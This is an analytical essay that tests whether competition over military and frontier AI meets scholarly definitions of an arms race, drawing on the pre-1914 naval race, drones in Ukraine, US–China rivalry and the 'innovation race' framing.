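Scholars define arms races differently, but four conditions cover most of their criteria. The states must see each other as rivals, build up unusually fast, respond to each other, and do so for a military purpose. Diehl and Lambach use a definition from the philosopher Peter Asaro, in which states speed each other up as they compete for superiority in the quantity or quality of their arms. Michael Wallace's stricter definition, which Scharre relies on, measures military spending and requires the rivals to have "roughly comparable" capabilities.

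The standard example of an arms race is the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Germany passed laws in 1898 and 1900 to build a large battle fleet, with Britain in mind. In 1906 Britain launched HMS Dreadnought, a battleship so much better than earlier ones that both navies largely had to start again. Germany raised its building rate to four large warships a year in 1908. The British government had an exaggerated fear that Germany was secretly building even faster, so it ordered eight in 1909 and built them.

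This case meets all four conditions, though not in a pure form, because German shipbuilders profited from the fleet and a popular pressure group campaigned for it. Freedman argues in the Cambridge collection that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as strategic need does. Wallace excludes growth that comes from domestic forces, but researchers who applied that exclusion strictly would have trouble finding any arms race. A more workable test is whether the build-up would have been much smaller without the rival.

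The table applies the four conditions to the naval race and to several competitions over AI.

| Competition | Rivals | Unusually fast build-up | Mutual response | Military purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, Britain and Germany | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Drones, Russia and Ukraine | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Drones and autonomous weapons, United States and China | yes | planned in the United States, unclear in China | some signs | yes |
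| Military AI as a whole | yes | unclear | some signs | partly |
| Frontier models | mainly companies | yes | mainly between companies | mainly commercial |

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* points out that arms races do not reliably cause wars, and that much depends on the underlying rivalry and on whether states are really reacting to each other. Whether they are therefore affects the risk of war as well as whether their competition counts as an arms race.

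### Drones and autonomous weapons

Russia and Ukraine are the clearest case of an arms race. Each side's jamming has led the other to build drones that can resist it, and both have increased production very quickly. The main objection is that they are at war. Samuel Huntington's well-known 1958 definition covers only peacetime build-ups, since any country under attack will make weapons as fast as it can.

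It is also mainly a race in drones, with AI playing a smaller role. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that the drones in Ukraine did not really cooperate with one another. He thinks ten thousand drones that each find their own target are very different from ten thousand that plan an attack together. If software that lets drones plan together starts to work, AI will matter much more to this competition.

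Scharre does accept one looser sense of the term. Biologists speak of an arms race when a predator gets faster and its prey then gets faster too, so that neither gains. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* argues that armies could get into a similar "arms race in speed", as each automates more decisions to keep up with the other. Neither army would need to spend more, so the race would not meet Wallace's test. Jamming and counter-jamming in Ukraine already resemble this, although the two sides there are competing more over radio links and guidance than over speed of decision.

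The evidence for an arms race between the United States and China is thinner. They are plainly rivals, the Pentagon plans very rapid growth in autonomous weapons, and there are some signs that each side responds to the other. But China publishes too little for outsiders to tell whether its own build-up is abnormally fast. This looks like the early part of an arms race, though better data on Chinese spending could strengthen or weaken that view.

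Diehl and Lambach expected legal limits to hold this competition back. They wrote that international law prohibited the use of fully autonomous combat systems and that all parties seemed to accept the existing rules. The Geneva talks of November 2026 ended without agreement that any such weapon should be banned, which weakens at least one of their reasons for doubting a full arms race.

### Military AI as a whole

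Heather Roff, a political scientist, objected in 2019 that AI is not a weapon but a technology that people can build into weapons, hospitals and warehouses. Asaro, whom Diehl and Lambach quote, made the same objection jokingly, saying that it seemed "a bit silly" to imagine great powers in an arms race over statistical methods and that "math race" would be more accurate.

The objection is right about AI in general, but AI's peaceful uses don't prevent an arms race in weapons that depend on it. Steam turbines powered passenger liners and generated electricity, but they also powered HMS Dreadnought, the first battleship to use them, and were part of the naval arms race between Britain and Germany. According to Diehl and Lambach, Roff accepts that there can be a race in autonomous weapons, because they do count as weapons. Her argument is against treating everything that armed forces do with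 AI as an arms race. Some of it, such as the software that helps American mechanics find spare parts, has little to do with how many drones China builds.

Scharre's best-known objection is that the Pentagon spends far too little on military AI for it to be an arms race. In 2021 he put the share at roughly 0.7 per cent of the Pentagon's budget. In the interview with Rodriguez four years later he put it at about 1 per cent, from a Bloomberg estimate that was already a couple of years old. "That's not an arms race. That's not even a priority", he said, and suggested that the Pentagon's real priority was the Joint Strike Fighter, a crewed aircraft.

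Wallace's test measures growth, though, and a small part of a budget can grow fast without changing the total much. Suppose a military spends $5 billion of its $700 billion budget on AI and doubles that to $10 billion in a year, while everything else grows by 4 per cent. Total spending rises by 4.7 per cent, which Wallace would call normal. The military could double its AI spending several years in a row before the total showed anything unusual. Growth in AI spending alone can also mislead, because any new budget line grows fast at first. A country that raises its spending on a technology from $1 million to $10 million has increased it tenfold but still spends very little. To show an arms race, AI spending would have to grow fast and also be large enough that a rival couldn't safely ignore it.

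By that standard, Scharre's objection is weaker than it was in 2021 but still has some force. The Pentagon's request of $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare office is 3.6 per cent of its proposed budget. Only part of the request is for AI, and the Senate's draft bill would provide much less. Spending is also a poor measure of software. If a company releases a better model at the same price, an army's targeting system can improve a great deal without a larger budget. Asaro's definition allows for this because it includes the quality of arms, but it also makes ordinary modernisation harder to distinguish from a race.

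Scharre prefers to call the contest between the United States and China an "adoption competition". He told Rodriguez that both countries will have roughly the same AI, so the outcome depends on which military learns to use it. He thought a lead of six to twelve months between companies meant nothing if the American military was "charitably five years behind" them. He is right to emphasize adoption, but the military was already less than five years behind in some areas. Anthropic first released Claude in 2023, and Central Command was using it to rank targets in Iran in early 2026.

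In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that AI's largest effects on national power may come through the economy, as those of steam and steel did in the industrial revolution. China made about a third of the world's manufactured goods in 1790 and 6 per cent in 1900. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. These figures support his claim that AI is more like industrial technology than like a missile. But they also suggest that falling behind is dangerous, which makes the comparison less reassuring than his conclusion. A country could lose more relative power in a contest over a general technology than in many arms races.

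### The contest over frontier models

AI companies are building fast. An essay in Foreign Affairs reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend trillions of dollars on chips, data centres and energy. It is less clear who the rivals are. Amadori and colleagues quote an analysis arguing that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as "a fiction", and that the race to AGI is mostly between American companies. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle's essay in the Cambridge collection, suggests why the two are confused. A few large firms are fighting for market share, which is close to a zero-sum game, and people are tempted to project that competition onto the firms' home countries.

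Coyle is right that when one company wins a customer, another usually loses one, while two countries can both get richer from AI. But the American government has also acted as a competitor. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Biden administration imposed sweeping controls on China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Amadori and colleagues quote journalists who concluded, after speaking privately to Biden's senior officials, that every move was "calculated to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

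That is good evidence of an American contest with China, but weaker evidence of an arms race, because export controls slow the other side down instead of adding to one's own weapons. CEPA, a Washington think tank, warns that "tripping opponents" can also harm American investment and innovation. An arms race requires both sides to compete, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that there is less public evidence of a matching effort in China. A secret Chinese programme would strengthen the case that there is a race.

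The two countries' resources are also unequal. American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 per cent, according to the essay in Foreign Affairs. By that measure the two countries don't meet Wallace's condition of roughly comparable capabilities, although their best models are much closer in quality. The gap in computing power might matter less for weapons than for chatbots, because the software that guides a Ukrainian drone runs on a small computer.

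The commercial purpose of frontier models is a better reason not to call the competition an arms race, but that purpose is becoming less clear-cut. Chatham House (2026), a British research institute, lists growth in AI with both civilian and military uses among the pressures that lead more countries to develop their own. It expects this to produce a more fragmented and security-focused world with several centres of AI. If the Pentagon meets its target for fielding new commercial models quickly, companies that compete for office customers will also be supplying weapons planners.

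### An innovation race instead

*Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) proposes the term "geopolitical innovation race" instead of "arms race". Based on a study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the EU, it describes networks of states, companies and researchers that compete for technological supremacy while also working together.

They say the competition over AI differs from an arms race in four ways. Everyone can gain from AI, so the contest isn't always zero-sum. The competitors are networks instead of unified states. These networks want wealth and status as well as security. And governments leave the meaning of AI open, so their documents only occasionally describe it as a weapon. One Chinese text mentions "killer bees", but the strategies more often present AI as a key technology for the whole economy.

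This describes the competition over AI in general better than "arms race" does. But the naval rivalry before 1914 had some of the same features. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other while they built battleships, private shipyards and steelmakers were deeply involved in the building, and the German emperor wanted a great fleet partly for prestige. A contest can have several motives and many participants and still contain an arms race.

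The evidence is also old. The strategy papers that Schmid and colleagues cite in their summary date from 2017 to 2021, and governments wrote them for the public. Hegseth's January 2026 memo, which refers to an AI arms race, would not fit well with those papers. Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that the American state and industry have become more closely linked since 2025. They also make only modest claims about cooperation. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), a notice from the research group of two of them, says opportunities for cross-border cooperation "exist, but are rarely used".

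Katja Grace, an AI researcher, questions the label for a different reason. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she argues that the situation is not clearly an arms race because going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish competitor. She concedes that this is hard to get across when the companies say they are racing and act like it. Her argument depends on defining an arms race by its incentives, whereas Wallace and Asaro define it by what states do. Under their definitions, two countries can race even if both would be better off not racing. Grace's point is therefore an important objection to step three of the argument, but it doesn't refute step five.

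The choice of name can affect which policy a government chooses. Diplomats can try to limit an arms race by counting weapons or banning some of them. That approach makes little sense for an innovation race, for which Schmid and colleagues recommend common standards and regulation. Autonomous weapons fit the term "arms race" and general AI fits "innovation race", so a government that used one term for both would probably choose the wrong remedy for one of them.

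### Whether the phrase itself speeds up the race

Many critics of the phrase worry more about its effects than its accuracy. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. It warns that developers might cut corners on safety and that the danger of conflict might grow. Verity Harding, who directs the project behind the Cambridge essays, calls the framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy that fosters nationalism" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She argues that leaders who believe in the race will never agree to slow down, because nobody knows where the finish line is.

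The mechanism has a precedent. Scharre recounts that Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War came partly from fears about French work on poison gas. The gas made soldiers on both sides suffer and gave neither much advantage. The British naval scare of 1909 was similar. In both cases, though, people were reacting to a specific claim about what a rival was building. A general phrase like "arms race" is less certain to have the same effect.

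The competition began before people commonly called it an arms race. According to Diehl and Lambach, the story of an AI arms race took hold from about 2016, but around 2014 the Pentagon had already begun to discuss its "Third Offset" strategy, which relied on AI to preserve American military superiority. What followed was partly a response to events. China published an ambitious AI plan in 2017, which some Americans called a "Sputnik moment", and the Pentagon set up a joint AI centre in 2018. Diehl and Lambach think the story then made each side watch the other more closely and helped politicians and entrepreneurs present their own projects as matters of national security.

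Officials have used the phrase "arms race" to ask for money. In 2018 Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official, called for more investment, saying there might be an AI arms race, "but we're not yet in it". Abiri finds that since 2022 politicians and industry leaders, especially in the United States, have increasingly invoked a race to resist regulation at home and abroad. These examples show that they expect the phrase to persuade people, but not how many decisions it has changed.

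Experiments could help, but there are few. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe ran one in a 2018 survey of American adults, in which each person read about the risks of an arms race with China, a nationalist message, a message about common humanity, or nothing. The messages had little effect on whether people wanted to invest more in military AI or cooperate with China. But reading a short text in a survey is a much weaker influence than years of headlines, and members of the public don't write defence budgets. Gallup found a larger effect in 2025 when it asked people to suppose that other countries already had autonomous weapons, so specific claims about a rival's weapons may matter more than the word "race".

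The phrase can also be used to argue for restraint, as it was in the 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons. That use has become less prominent. Imbrie and colleagues found that in 2015, American news stories about killer robots were almost as common as stories about AI competition. By 2020, they counted 96 mentions of killer robots and 728 of competition.

Harding suggests the Space Race as a better model, because diplomacy turned a dangerous rivalry into one with rules. But people called that a race too, and the United States and the Soviet Union still agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. They also negotiated limits on missiles while people spoke of a nuclear arms race. Belief in a race evidently doesn't prevent agreements. The American defence think tank NIPP (2026) argues that competition over technology comes from a deeper disagreement between the United States and China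 about how to organise the world. If so, no longer calling the competition a race would leave most of the problem unsolved.

A false claim about a rival is more dangerous than loose use of the phrase "arms race". *Why policymakers should beware claims of new “arms races”*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns of "suboptimal arming", political scientist Charles Glaser's term for a build-up poorly matched to the threats a state faces. The article points to nuclear competition, where fears of a rival's progress could be overblown. A government can guard against this by asking for evidence each time someone says that an enemy is ahead, which is harder than avoiding the phrase but more likely to prevent a wasteful programme.

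In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre urges states to avoid claims of an "AI arms race", which could encourage others to take shortcuts. He thinks spending money on safety research and testing would be even more effective, because a rival can dismiss a speech more easily than an expensive laboratory. The Pentagon has since done nearly the opposite, by declaring a race and cutting the staff of its testing office. The staff cuts give Chinese planners better evidence of whether the United States is racing than the declaration does.
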